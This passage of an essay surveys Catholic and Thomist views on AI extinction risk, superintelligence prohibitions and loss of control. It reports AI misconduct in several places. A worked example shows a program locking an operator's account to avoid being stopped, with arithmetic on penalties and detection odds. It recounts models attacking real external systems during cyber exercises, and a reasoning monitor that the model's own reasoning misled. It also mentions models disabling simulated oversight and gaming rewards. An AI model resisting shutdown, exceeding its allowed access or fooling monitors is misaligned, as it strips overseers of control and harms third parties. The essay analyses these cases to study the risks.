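Green used to think the danger lay almost entirely in how people would use AI. He told Camosy (2017) that the greatest worry was whether people would use it for good or for evil, not that it would become sentient and try to kill them. He saw a risk of extinction because people with evil desires might use AI to fulfil them efficiently, for example in a biological war. In *Risk*, that same summer, he dismissed as "mere mythology" the idea that an intelligence explosion would produce a godlike AI that fixed everything. He was criticizing the hope that AI would save humanity, so he may still have thought runaway self-improvement was possible.

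The 2018 paper still attributes the existential risk mainly to human choices, but it also covers unintended disasters. Green quotes a list of engineering problems, one of which is that a cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of mess might disable its vision so that it doesn't find any. He adds that a badly trained system might report a nuclear attack that isn't happening.

By about 2020, in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, Green had added AGI and superintelligence to his list of issues. In 2018 he had mentioned AGI as a name for artificial consciousness, but he now defined it as a system that does everything as well as an average human. Under the new definition, the danger depends on what a system can do, not on whether it is conscious. Green saw no reason why improvement would stop at the human level. He pointed out that whenever *Homo sapiens* met another intelligent human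 species, the other species either merged with ours or died out.

The comparison is suggestive, but Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* competed for the same food and land, and an AI system has no natural appetite for either. Green adds that "because AI is a tool" there may be ways to keep a balance between humans and machines, but he does not explain how a tool could become a rival.

Green is more tentative about machine minds than a strict Thomist. He told Camosy in 2017 that there were good reasons to assume an artificial person would not really be self-conscious, since "Simulations are not the real thing." A year later he called himself agnostic. He thought a close imitation of consciousness was no more likely to be conscious than forged money was to be real, but he allowed for an exception, because artificial rubies are chemically identical to natural ones. He wrote "I doubt it, but I cannot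 be certain" about whether consciousness could be copied that exactly. He also observed that fears of a robot rebellion assume consciousness and volition that machines may never have, though hackers could still turn robots against people.

These remarks are about consciousness, which is not what Aquinas meant by intellect. A dog is conscious because it sees and feels pain, but for Aquinas it has no intellect. Green could therefore be unsure whether a machine might feel and still be sure that it could never grasp a universal. He does not draw that distinction in the 2018 paper, but he puts the "agency" and "cognition" of machines in quotation marks and explains that he uses the words by analogy.

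At the July 2026 webinar, Green still described AI as unlike us, saying that language models learn from human language but then operate in a way that is "very alien". He nevertheless thinks that religious traditions of moral formation might help developers produce a model that does what people want, "which is to be good and not do bad things" (quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *The Pope is Warning About AI*). Sanders would use moral formation to prepare people for superintelligence, and Green would also try some of it on AI.

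### How fast should AI develop?

In the 2024 essay, Green declined to choose between slowing AI down and speeding it up. "Which view is correct is unclear", he wrote, and complained that a few small groups were running the experiment on everyone without a control group. He read the popes' calls to protect humanity from self-destruction as a firm stance in favour of caution. But caution alone does not decide the matter, because someone who expects AI to prevent the next pandemic, or who fears that a worse government will build it first, can call acceleration the cautious course.

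Two years later he was more willing to take a side. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a meaningful slowdown or pause in advanced AI development, and Green praised the company in comments to Christian, published in *Catholic expert commends Anthropic for global call to slow down AI*. He worried about "values lock-in". Once models design their own successors, the first one's values may pass to all the rest, and humans may no longer be able to correct them. A model that had learned to persuade its evaluators instead of being accurate could pass this tendency on indefinitely.

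Green also warns that the process might spiral out of control and create unfriendly versions. This would be a failure of drift, in which the values change because each model does not copy them faithfully enough. Lock-in is the opposite problem, caused by copying them too faithfully. A developer who fixed one problem might make the other worse, which is a reason to want people involved at every step.

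The Trump administration had just ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its models on national security grounds, and in the same interview Green said of the order that it was "better to be safe than sorry". He thought the caution understandable because one of the models had powerful abilities for cyberattack, but he was not asking the government to stop AI research. He also thought that the restrictions might be too strict, since they shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that American businesses should worry about government overreach.

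He did not ask for it in July either, when the webinar's moderator invited him to recommend one or two policies to lawmakers. He began with protecting children from AI and keeping deepfakes out of the information people rely on, and went on to education and international relations. He agreed that a failure of nuclear security would be a very great regret, but returned to what he called more mundane steps, especially for the next generation. He put these first although he had extinction in mind. Later in the same discussion, he said that some people call AI "the final exam", the point at which humanity has to become ethical enough not to destroy itself.

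In September, after leaders and employees of several AI companies had called for a slower pace, Green told Christian that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do, so others should respect their judgment. His argument has some merit, because people seldom ask a government to restrain their own industry, and when they do, it is some evidence that they are frightened. But people in the industry can know what a model can do without knowing whether a slowdown would last or what a rival country would do in the meantime. Green had described a disagreement about those consequences in 2024.

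Green also has ties to Anthropic. He reviewed the constitution the company wrote for its Claude models, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *The Priest Inside Anthropic's A.I*. The center's *What is Anthropic?* reports that he also joined other Catholic scholars in a friend-of-the-court brief on the company's behalf. His worry about extinction predates both, so these ties don't explain it. They are more of a reason to be careful with his praise of Anthropic and his view that its employees' judgment deserves particular respect.

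## Why does Paolo Benanti oppose building superintelligence?

Green opposes a reckless race to build AI because he wants the human species to survive. Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, goes further. He wants nobody to build superintelligence until the public consents and scientists agree that it would be safe and controllable. Yet he never mentions extinction in the essay explaining his reasons, which Transformer, a news site about AI policy, published in December 2025.

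Benanti told Ottolina (2023), in an interview for the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, that he once studied engineering and, as a friar, took a doctorate in the ethics of technology. Later that year the United Nations secretary-general appointed him to an advisory body of 39 AI experts.

### The argument of the essay

Benanti writes that human intelligence is a capacity for wisdom and moral reasoning, and is oriented toward truth and beauty. He calls these qualities of the soul, "not the output of probabilistic computation". In his view, mistaking data processing for wisdom is therefore "a grave spiritual and ontological error", meaning an error about what kind of thing a machine is. He asserts this without arguing for it, and nothing in the essay resembles Aquinas's argument from universals. Aquinas would probably have disliked the phrase "divine spark" (the quotation marks are Benanti's),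 because Aquinas denied that the soul is a piece of God.

Benanti argues that a machine without wisdom can serve people but should not rule them. He fears that developers will set up "a new, lifeless authority" without meaning to. They might build systems that nobody can control, or people might hand over too many critical decisions. He calls both "morally unacceptable", which is why he wants superintelligence held back.

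Whether a machine's lack of wisdom should deny it authority over a decision depends on how grave the decision is, as Benanti indicates when he discusses killing and imprisonment. Nobody objects to a thermostat deciding when to heat a house. But to delegate decisions about killing or imprisonment to a machine, Benanti writes, "is to strip the acts of their moral weight". A judge who sends a man to prison can understand what she is doing to him and answer for it. If a machine sentences him, he loses his liberty without anyone having judged him.

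This argument would apply even to a machine whose sentences were fairer than any judge's, so it is hard to refute by improving the machine. But a defendant might reasonably prefer a fairer sentence to a judge who can be held accountable, and Benanti does not say why that preference would be wrong.

Benanti also insists that AI systems can never hold rights, and that developers, companies and governments must answer for what the systems do. He says rights should belong only to those capable of duties and moral reflection. As written, this is too strong, because it excludes newborn babies, whose rights no Catholic theologian would deny. He presumably means that rights belong to beings whose nature is to reflect, even if they cannot do so yet. That reading includes newborns, but it makes his claim about rights depend on the same account of the soul that he has not defended.

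Benanti's description of superintelligence is also puzzling. He says its makers want "to surpass the faculties that define our species". If those faculties are wisdom and moral reasoning, and both belong to the soul, no machine could surpass them and there would be nothing to forbid. He must mean that machines could surpass human performance. He allows that they might reach the "functional benchmarks" of AGI. Whether lacking a soul limits what a machine can do is a separate question.

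### The Rome appeal and the October statement

Much of the essay's wording comes from an appeal that Benanti had helped a group of scientists, lawyers, entrepreneurs and activists write three months earlier. They wrote it for the third World Meeting on Human Fraternity, which the Vatican hosted on 12 and 13 September 2025, and addressed it to the pope, global leaders and "all People of Good Will". The meeting's organizers included St Peter's Basilica and the Fratelli Tutti Foundation (Leo XIV, 2025, *Audience with participants in the “World Meeting on Human Fraternity”*).

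*Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025), an issue of the LeggeZero newsletter, gives one drafter's account of how the appeal was written. Benanti met at the Vatican with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and with Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The 2024 Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton followed online. They debated the meaning of "superintelligence" and argued over commas. A copy of the appeal, *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025), lists eighteen drafters and names Benanti as scientific coordinator. He therefore had a leading part, but nobody can safely attribute a particular sentence to him.

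The appeal *Fraternity in the age of AI* discusses superintelligence under the principle that AI must be a tool, not an authority. It calls it morally unacceptable to build systems that nobody can control or to delegate too many decisions to AI, and demands that the law forbid both. It therefore concludes that nobody should be free to develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until there is "clear and broad public consent". It also calls for a binding international treaty and an independent institution with the power to enforce it.

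The statement that Benanti signed in October 2025 makes nearly the same demand in one sentence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments would lift only once there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in" for the plan. The resemblance is unsurprising, since Tegmark, whose institute organized the statement, had taken part in the Rome discussions. The institute also funds Transformer's publisher, as Transformer disclosed when it reported the launch. Because the appeal, the statement and the essay came from one circle of people within about three months, they are better evidence of how firmly Benanti holds the position than of how many others reached it independently.

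The signatories are an unusual mix. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser. The religious leaders include two American evangelicals, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Benanti is the only Catholic priest or theologian in the announcement, but others may well have signed since, because the institute now counts more than 134,000 signatures.

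The appeal and the October statement use different definitions of the AI to be prohibited, which affects how much the prohibition would cover. The appeal refers to "agentic technologies with the potential to surpass human intelligence", which could include a system that beat people at many tasks and failed at others. The statement's preamble sets a higher bar, describing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, according to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, who also signed the statement.

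### What Benanti said before 2025

In April 2023 Ottolina asked Benanti whether he agreed with Bill Gates, who praised the power of AI, or with Elon Musk, who wanted to stop everything because of the risk of extinction. Benanti thought both were wrong to judge a phenomenon once and for all. He said that a club has always been both a tool and a weapon, and that ethics means continuing to ask questions. He feared "natural stupidity" most. He used the same phrase that November with Panettiere (2023), and warned that stupidity could turn AI into a deadly weapon.

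He was already thinking about control, however. In the April interview he mentioned a note in OpenAI's GPT-4 documentation that large systems seemed to develop a kind of purpose of their own, which sounded like a desire for power and wealth. Benanti did not know why, but he guessed that it was an unwanted by-product of training, much as the chemistry that produced aspirin had also produced heroin. He added that when computer scientists say a system has agency, they simply mean that they cannot fully control what it does. He did not conclude that anyone should stop building such systems.

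In December 2023, an interviewer in Vatican Media's *L'Intelligenza Artificiale sia al servizio del bene comune* reminded Benanti of the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI might end humanity. Benanti replied by distinguishing innovation, which makes a technique more powerful, from development, which turns it to the common good. He said that the atomic bomb was an innovation on the pistol, but that nobody thinks it is better. The distinction is a good one, but it leaves open whether Hawking was right.

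Later in the same conversation, he said that people give a machine its goals, as when someone tells a robot to clean the house, and the machine adapts how it pursues them. If people choose those goals carelessly, he said, the outcome can be catastrophic "even without the presence of a conscious machine".

By March 2024 Benanti had a different worry, that chatbots could "fracture us from reality". He said this in a talk in Rome, which Detroit Catholic reported in *Franciscan AI expert warns of technology becoming a 'pseudo-religion'* (2024).

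His view of what to do has changed since 2023, though less than it first appears. The letter associated with Musk asked for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, while the October statement would not restrict ordinary AI. Someone could refuse to support the letter and sign the statement without changing their mind. The comparison of AI with a club is harder to reconcile with the appeal. If AI is good or bad only according to who uses it, no kind of AI is wrong to build. The appeal names one that is, AI that nobody can control, and its danger would not depend on who uses it.

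Benanti does not explain the change in his essay. Drafting with Bengio, Russell and Tegmark over a summer may have persuaded him, or he may have reacted to the money pouring into superintelligence, which he mentions at the start. His tone has stayed fairly mild. In September 2026 he told a German newspaper that the point was to ask "How much is too much?", not to condemn AI or idolize it, according to *KI-Berater des Papstes*, a report by the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress. He gave the example of a mobile phone, whose buyer owns the hardware but only licenses the software, so the company can still dictate how she uses it.

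### Is the wrong in the surrender or in the danger?

Judging by his essay, Benanti probably opposes superintelligence because people would surrender responsibility for their own lives, rather than because it might kill them. He says religious people and many scientists fear "the eclipse of human agency", and he urges readers to "reject the temptation to abdicate our agency". He also wants people to have a right to live free of AI altogether, which would do little to protect them from a machine that could kill everyone.

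Benanti's changes to the wording of the appeal are modest evidence for the same conclusion, since he may only have been shortening and polishing it. The appeal warns against "unintentional and catastrophic effects" of bad design, such as deception, addiction and loss of autonomy. Benanti keeps those examples but drops the word "catastrophic". The appeal also opposes an irresponsible race towards ever more powerful AI, and he adds that such a race puts "technological supremacy over human freedom".

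Some evidence supports the second explanation. Benanti asks for proof that developers can build superintelligence safely as well as controllably, and his remark about the cleaning robot shows he thinks a machine with badly chosen ends could cause a catastrophe. The October statement's preamble also lists "potential human extinction" among the concerns that superintelligence has raised. Russell, who signed too, described the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that might well cause extinction. But a person could sign the one-sentence demand beneath the preamble without sharing every concern it lists. The physical violence discussed in Benanti's own essay comes from people letting machines make lethal decisions in war, courts and hospitals.

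Even if the only thing wrong with building superintelligence is that people would surrender control to it, the demand for proof of control still makes sense. Someone who thinks people must stay in charge has good reason to ask whether they can before anyone builds a system they could not switch off, even a gentle one that would run the world well.

The demand for safety is harder to explain if Benanti's only concern is human agency. A kind machine that nobody could overrule would be safe, but he would still have to forbid it. He could correctly reply that a machine that killed everyone would also end human agency, but that is an indirect reason to object to the killing. The word "safely" is much more natural if he also fears the deaths themselves.

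Proof that a superintelligence could be controlled would not be enough, either. It could meet both conditions of the October statement and still come to rule humanity once people had lost the habit of governing themselves. The Rome appeal handles this risk better because it separately forbids people to delegate too much.

The demand for public consent fits a concern about surrendering human control better than a concern about danger. A new bridge doesn't need a referendum as long as it will stand up. But a company that sets out to change how everybody lives, without asking them, is already taking a decision away from them. Benanti's principles imply that the public can approve a machine as a tool but has no right to let one govern, however large the majority in favor.

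Zvi Mowshowitz recounts that the policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the October statement because a worldwide ban would need a global organization with almost unchecked power. This is a difficulty for anyone who cares mainly about human agency, since such a body might take as many decisions away from ordinary people as the machines would. Others replied that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralizing power in this way. LeggeZero suggests a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with inspectors who could enter large AI laboratories. The inspectors would have a good deal of power over the laboratories but would not govern anyone else.

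## How can a machine without intellect or will escape human control?

Benanti can oppose superintelligence without deciding whether a machine could turn against its makers. Those who fear that an AI system will itself escape control face the Thomist argument that this cannot happen. It holds that a machine could escape control only if it had ends of its own, that only a being with a will has such ends, and that a will requires an intellect, which no machine has.

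Catholics can answer that a system may pursue a goal effectively without willing anything, that it may be more dangerous because it understands nothing, or that people may lose control by giving it away. All three answers accept that a machine has no intellect or will, but deny that it must have them before people can lose control of it. Aquinas never taught that it must, so a Thomist can reject that premise without changing Aquinas's account of the soul.

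### Goals without a will

Aquinas thought that many things pursue ends without having an intellect. In the *Summa Theologiae* (I-II, question 1, article 2), he argues that everything that acts does so for an end. Rational beings direct themselves to their ends, while things without reason need something else to direct them, as an archer directs an arrow at a target.

He also describes a sheep that runs from a wolf because it perceives a natural enemy, not because the wolf's colour or shape offends its eyes (I, question 78, article 4). The sheep does this without any concept of death or of wolves in general. The comparison with a computer is imperfect, because a sheep has senses and an appetite, while a computer, like an arrow, has neither.

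Another passage is more relevant to computers (I-II, question 13, article 2). An objector points out that a hound chasing a stag to a three-way crossroads will sniff at two of the roads and, if it finds no scent, run down the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas replies that the reason it shows belongs to God, who made hounds. He compares the hound to an arrow, which flies straight as if it could steer, and to clocks and other machines that people build. So he accepts that things, including machines, can behave as if they were reasoning when they are not.

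Green, Camosy and Sanders do not argue from these passages. The application to AI is a reconstruction of how they might argue, as is the following example.

Suppose a program scores 100 for finishing a task and nothing if somebody stops it first. There is a 20% chance that somebody will, so its expected score is 0.8 × 100, or 80. The program can also lock an operator's account, which lowers its score by 5 points but cuts the chance of being stopped to 2%. Its expected score is then 0.98 × 100 − 5, or 93. A program that selects the action with the highest expected score will lock the account.

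The program has no desire to survive, and nobody told it to avoid being stopped. It rates an action lower for getting it stopped only because being stopped lowers the score. The arithmetic is the same for booking flights as for designing drugs, so the task hardly matters. Locking the account would be worthwhile as long as doing so took fewer than 18 points off the score.

The designers could penalize the program for locking the account, but this works only if the overseers catch it often enough. If a 30-point penalty always applied, the expected score would fall from 93 to 63, and the program would leave the account alone. If the overseers catch the action with probability *d*, the expected score is 93 − 30*d*, which drops below the 80 expected for leaving the account alone only when *d* is above about 43%. The designers could instead award the full 100 points whenever somebody stops the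 program, so that interfering would not raise its score. But if they set that award slightly too high, the program will try to get itself stopped.

The Thomist argument confuses two senses of "ends of its own". An end could be the machine's own because the machine willed it, which Thomists say is impossible, or only because no human intended it. Locking the account is the machine's own end only in the second sense, but the operator still loses access.

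Michael Augros, a philosopher at Thomas Aquinas College, seems to accept part of this. In a ten-part lecture series on Aquinas and AI, he argues that machines never think or understand. According to a summary of the last lecture on the blog Real Physics, *Our Coming AI Dominion* (2026), he concedes that machines can perform almost all human tasks, possibly better than people do, but holds that they cannot originate goals. The blogger adds that a machine will not avoid fire to preserve itself unless somebody programs that drive into it.

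This is wrong about any machine that can plan. A robot that scores points for delivering parcels, and can predict that a fire would destroy it, will go around the fire because otherwise the parcels won't arrive, even if its makers never thought about fire. Augros may be right that a machine's goals must ultimately come from people, but this limits the danger much less than it seems to, because a machine can find many unwelcome ways to pursue a harmless goal. In an interview, National Catholic Register's *No, AI Doesn’t Have a Soul*, he himself listed "AI itself getting out of control and really causing problems" as one of three dangers, though he did not explain how it could happen.

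Other Catholic publications have made parts of the argument without mentioning Aquinas. Notre Dame Magazine's *Too Smart for Our Own Good?* warns that a sufficiently clever system could disable its own off switch, and quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* denies that AI thinks but describes it as "achieving goals" by computation and finding solutions that its programmers did not foresee. Sanders also makes part of the argument by describing the July 2026 incidents as "obedience" rather than rebellion.

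The example proves only that a system could resist control without a will. Developers do not program today's language models to calculate expected scores, but training may lead the models to behave as if they did. This has to be tested, and the experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight suggest that it sometimes happens.

### Nothing to hold it back

A prudent person notices when circumstances have changed and an instruction no longer makes sense. Suppose a doctor tells a nurse to give a patient a sedative at eight o'clock. If she finds him barely breathing, she will not give it. For Aquinas, prudence is a virtue of the practical intellect, so a machine cannot have it. A machine in the nurse's place would withhold the sedative only if its programming or training happened to cover the case.

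Gonçalo Costa, who writes as The Respectable Thomist, thinks the fear of AI is confused, but his argument provides the best material for this reply. In *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind*, he complains that films about killer robots get the relation between intellect and will backwards by giving the machine arbitrary desires and treating its intelligence as a means of satisfying them. Since the will, for Aquinas, follows the intellect, Costa concludes that a truly intelligent machine would see far more clearly than people do that exterminating humanity is evil. "A real Artificial Intelligence can never exist", he writes, and if it did, "it would never wipe out the human race".

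Even for a Thomist, great intelligence does not guarantee goodness. Aquinas believed that the fallen angels chose evil despite having intellects far superior to ours. Costa says that the will follows the intellect as long as the passions do not dominate us, but according to Aquinas, angels have no bodies and no passions of that kind, so passions cannot explain their choice.

Costa also concludes that real machines have no intellect. If moral insight is what would stop a superior intelligence from killing everyone, and no machine can have it, then no machine has that reason to stop. Costa contrasts true reason with "the sociopathic blindness of algorithmatized silicon". He considers a machine with a true intellect and a machine with none, but not a machine that has none and is still very good at getting results.

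Others who deny that machines understand see a danger in that lack of understanding. According to *AI Doesn't Know What It's Doing*, an essay in the American religious journal *First Things*, AI works only with symbols and has no contact with the reality behind them. A system might therefore meet a situation nobody had programmed it for "and do something that leads to disaster". In *Comment*, an editorial in the journal *New Blackfriars*, the English Dominican Robert Verrill (2023) suspects that a machine producing "convincing falsehoods" could be more dangerous to society than one that reliably told the truth.

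Whether a system's lack of conscience is dangerous, and how much it matters, depends on what the system can do. Catholics who stress this lack use it to explain different dangers. In First Things, it explains accidents, because a system that misreads the world should not run a power grid. But for people to lose control irreversibly, the system must read the world rather well and still take no account of the people in it. Explaining that danger by a missing conscience depends on the further argument that a machine can have goals without a will.

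### People who hand over control

The remaining reply is that people are the danger. Augros told the National Catholic Register that C. S. Lewis had foreseen the real trouble in *The Abolition of Man*, and that it was less a takeover by technology than "a way for other human beings to control other human beings". The blogger who summarized his lectures first wondered whether true intelligence would help humanity if machines outperformed it, and whether people might become revered figureheads without power, like the Japanese emperors under the shoguns. The blogger then decided that this was the wrong fear and that "our AI overlords will be human", since machines get their purposes from people.

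First Things predicts that people will give AI systems more responsibility than the systems can handle, out of overconfidence rather than malice, because modern societies have become too complicated to run without computers. Verrill gives the example of a fully self-driving car. Under the Catholic social principle of subsidiarity, a central authority should not take over decisions that people can make well for themselves. In a car that never needs a driver, however, engineers have already made the safety decisions, and they will not be in the car if it crashes.

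Thomists can readily accept this reply, and Benanti's essay uses it to support a prohibition while denying that machines have any wisdom. But the reply explains passive loss of control much better than active loss. People who have merely handed decisions over can in principle take them back. They might fail to because of the kind of dependence Green warns about, or because the system obstructs them, which human folly alone does not explain.

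Saying that the overlords will be human also wrongly suggests that AI would be safe in the hands of people with good purposes. For example, the owner of the program that locked the operator's account may have wanted only to book some flights.

### The same incidents in two vocabularies

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its models' break-ins is a useful test case because a Thomist and a safety researcher can both describe what happened. The company had disclosed three incidents in July and had since found a fourth. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to retrieve hidden information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left it connected, and the models attacked real outside systems in runs lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

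In July Anthropic had considered these incidents closer to operational failures, since the models regularly wrote that they were in a simulation. It revised that view after further experiments. Researchers edited the record of the run that worried them most to make it clearer that the systems were real, then restarted the model from points partway through. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the task history, those copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system.

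Other models behaved differently. One identified its surroundings as real and stopped at once, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the first result may have been luck. Another identified its target as a real company but treated it as within the scope of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, that model went ahead much less often.

A Thomist could describe the events this way. People set an end, finding the hidden information, and the machine moved toward it as an instrument. It never judged that it was in a simulation, because only an intellect can judge, so it neither lied nor deceived itself. The sentences it produced about being in a simulation were not testimony. Michael Pakaluk, a professor at the Catholic University of America, argued in a talk to the Pontifical Academy of St Thomas Aquinas that an AI can never be a "witness" in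 Socrates' sense, someone who stands behind what he affirms (text in Pakaluk (2026), *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence*). In this account, the instrument was defective because it moved toward its immediate end without regard for other ends a prudent person would have considered, such as leaving strangers' property alone. People are responsible for the defect and for the open connection.

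A safety researcher would say that the models were misaligned. Anthropic identifies two problems. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. First the isolation of the test environment failed, and then so did the training that should have made the models behave well anyway. Humans did not fully lose control, since the models never departed from the exercises, concealed nothing and did not try to evade oversight.

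The two accounts fit the same records and call for much the same repairs, and neither refers to a will. They differ on whether "biased reasoning" is really reasoning, but the experiments do not depend on the answer, because they measure how a model's behaviour changes when the evidence changes.

Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the worst incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. On the Thomist account, the model had no intellect or will with which to deceive, but the safeguard would have failed anyway, which should trouble anyone who finds that account reassuring.

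The incidents are weaker evidence for the danger in the worked example. None of the models tried to prevent people from stopping it, and in some cases a model tried to stop the task itself. The incidents show that a system can pursue a goal past the limits its makers intended, which is only the first part of what escaping control would require.

### Does a machine without an intellect have limited abilities?

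The argument so far has assumed that machines without an intellect might become very capable, which many Catholics have doubted. In December 2014, after Hawking had warned about AI, the Catholic news site Aleteia (2014) told readers to "take heart", arguing that he had defined intelligence too narrowly and left out the grace that enlightens the intellect. *A Tale of Talents*, an article on a Syro-Malabar Catholic website, reasons that AI is an intelligent tool without sentience and that "as such, AI cannot be seen as a threat to humanity". But a tool without sentience can still be dangerous, as a dam can be to the people who live below it. The article draws on the engineer Thomas B. Fowler, whose book *The Real Dangers of AI* includes a chapter on the subject (Fowler, 2026).

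The philosopher Edward Feser has defended Aquinas's account of the mind at length. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) answers four academics who had argued in *Nature* that AI already has it. They defined general intelligence by the tasks a system can perform. Feser compares this to defining gold as a yellow metal, which would make pyrite gold. He says intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. In his view, skill in mathematics or language follows from intelligence but is not the same thing.

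Feser also argues that computers respond to the physical properties of symbols, never to their meanings. The letters in "love" usually express the concept of love, so a program that handles the letters well can produce what a person might have written. When someone exposes the program's failures, its makers can improve it, but the result is only "a more convincing simulation". He compares AI to stage magic, which will never become real magic however good the conjurors get, because their methods are not of the right kind.

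None of this limits what a computer can do. Feser expects the simulation to improve, and he names no task that it will never be able to do. A reader asked in the comments whether any specific behaviour required intelligence and would therefore always be beyond computers. Another reader replied that the question had nothing to do with the subject. If that reader is right about Feser, his argument gives no reassurance about safety. In an exchange in The New Atlantis, a writer likewise wondered how far he would "concede that the AI project might get someday", whatever the theoretical objections.

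The comparison with magic can also mislead. A conjuror who pretends to saw his assistant in half leaves her unharmed, so simulated magic lacks the effects of real magic. But a chess program that simulates thinking can still beat its opponent. Planning, persuasion and computer programming are like chess in this respect, because a machine can do them effectively whether or not it understands what it is doing.

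Feser's other writing on AI doesn't settle what he thinks about the risk. Mind Matters' *If Computers Are Intelligent, Climbing a Tree Is Flying* (2019) quotes his review of a book by Gary Smith. Feser summarized the book as suggesting that the real danger of AI is that it will "remain dumber than we are", but that was Smith's thesis. In *Leo XIV contra new Babel*, Feser (2026) lists the dangers the pope sees in the information age, including concentrated power, lost jobs and the manipulation of what people read. Loss of control is not among them, but Feser was summarizing an encyclical and may have a view he didn't give there.

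Among the Dominicans, Aquinas's order, Verrill comes closest to claiming a limit on what machines can do. He writes that humans can recognize when a conclusion follows necessarily from its premises. The Thomist tradition holds that this requires an immaterial intellect, and he would not expect an entirely material thing to do it in every situation. In 2023 he found that ChatGPT struggled with valid arguments that had false premises. He admitted that if later versions mastered this, it "would surely challenge traditional arguments for the immateriality of the human intellect".

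Today's leading models routinely do such exercises. Verrill could fairly reply that they still make mistakes and that he spoke of every situation. But people make mistakes in logic too, so an occasional error cannot show that a thinker has no intellect. His candour also reveals a problem with tying the doctrine of the soul to a forecast about software, since each new model becomes a possible objection to the doctrine. A Thomist would do better to say that the soul explains how people understand, and not to predict what machines can produce without understanding.

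Two other Dominicans do not address the question in the published descriptions of their lectures. Ramelow (2025), in *AI and Ethics*, discusses risks to human dignity, relationships, moral growth and authenticity. James Brent, in a talk for the Thomistic Institute, asks whether AI is intelligent and whether it is a person, and relies on Aquinas for both answers. It would be unfair to count either as denying the danger.

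Aquinas's view needs an extra premise to imply a limit on what machines can do. The premise is that, for some task, only something able to grasp universals could produce the right output. Aquinas does not supply it, and his example of the hound counts against it. It is also doubtful because a large enough table could contain good answers to any finite list of questions without understanding any of them. Nobody could build a table that covered a physicist's career, but only because it would be too large in practice, and engineers may find a shorter way to the same answers. A reader who commented on Benanti's essay wrote that even if people have souls and machines don't, "that doesn't mean we know what exactly souls *do*".

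Aquinas offers one behavioural test of reason and choice. In his reply about the hound, he says that animals of one kind all act in the same way, which shows that they do not reason or choose. Machines may not be as inflexible as a Thomist might hope, since the Vatican itself describes AI as adapting to new situations.

An essay in First Things draws on the history of philosophy to argue that AI will never "take over". It says AI follows David Hume's theory that the mind receives impressions from the senses and assembles ideas out of them. Because Hume could not explain how people form abstract ideas, the essay concludes that machines built on his theory will not have any. It also draws a comparison with early telescope makers, who expected better glass to bring unlimited improvement because they did not know that diffraction limits even a perfect lens. The essay expects AI to be poorly suited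 to most tasks that require spontaneous decisions in uncertain environments.

The telescope comparison is a fair warning against assuming that progress will continue forever. But a physicist can use diffraction to calculate how sharp an image a given lens can produce, while the essay's account of Hume gives no way to work out which tasks will remain beyond machines. Its examples of failure, such as chatbots that could not tell whether a number was prime, come from early models. The essay also cites the smartphone's lack of any sign of sentience as evidence that decades of faster hardware have changed nothing essential, but sentience is irrelevant if the danger comes from what a system does. The models in Anthropic's incidents spent many hours making decisions in an environment that nobody had prepared for them. They made some of those decisions badly but could still reach the outside systems.

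Some Catholics still recommend arguments that what AI can do is limited. In June 2026 a Catholic World Report columnist told everyone working with AI to read "Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized" (*AI Humans and the Real Limits of Machines*, 2026). Others distinguish AI from the human intellect without relying on such a limit. In *What Can We Learn from Aquinas About AI?*, Klima (2025) distinguishes the human intellect from AGI because people form universal concepts, but allows that AGI could be a powerful tool. Thomas Marschler, who teaches dogmatic theology at Augsburg, said in an interview that nobody in Aquinas's time could have imagined machines that solve problems as intelligent people do or "even surpass them" (Catholic World Report, *What would Thomas Aquinas make of AI?*). Thomas Aquinas College likewise describes Augros's final lecture as explaining why AI can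 outperform people in speed and precision "without possessing intelligence".

Someone can therefore deny that machines understand and still expect them to become extremely capable. But it is easy to go from denying that they understand to denying that they will become so capable, and in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Haggstrom suspects that Leo did this in paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*.

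### Blame, moral status and virtue

The denial of intellect matters much more once something has gone wrong. For Aquinas, only acts that come from a deliberate will deserve praise or blame, so a machine cannot be guilty of anything. But he holds that people can be guilty of harm they did not intend. He excuses someone who kills by accident while doing something lawful and taking proper care, but not someone who neglects that care (II-II, question 64, article 8). By this standard, the important question about the break-ins is who should have checked the internet connection. Any developer who made the same mistake after September 2026 would have a much weaker excuse.

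Under this standard, there may not always be a culprit. A large AI system has many makers, and it might do something terrible that none of them foresaw, even if each took reasonable care. Aquinas would call that an accident. Legislators who want somebody to answer for it would have to assign liability in advance.

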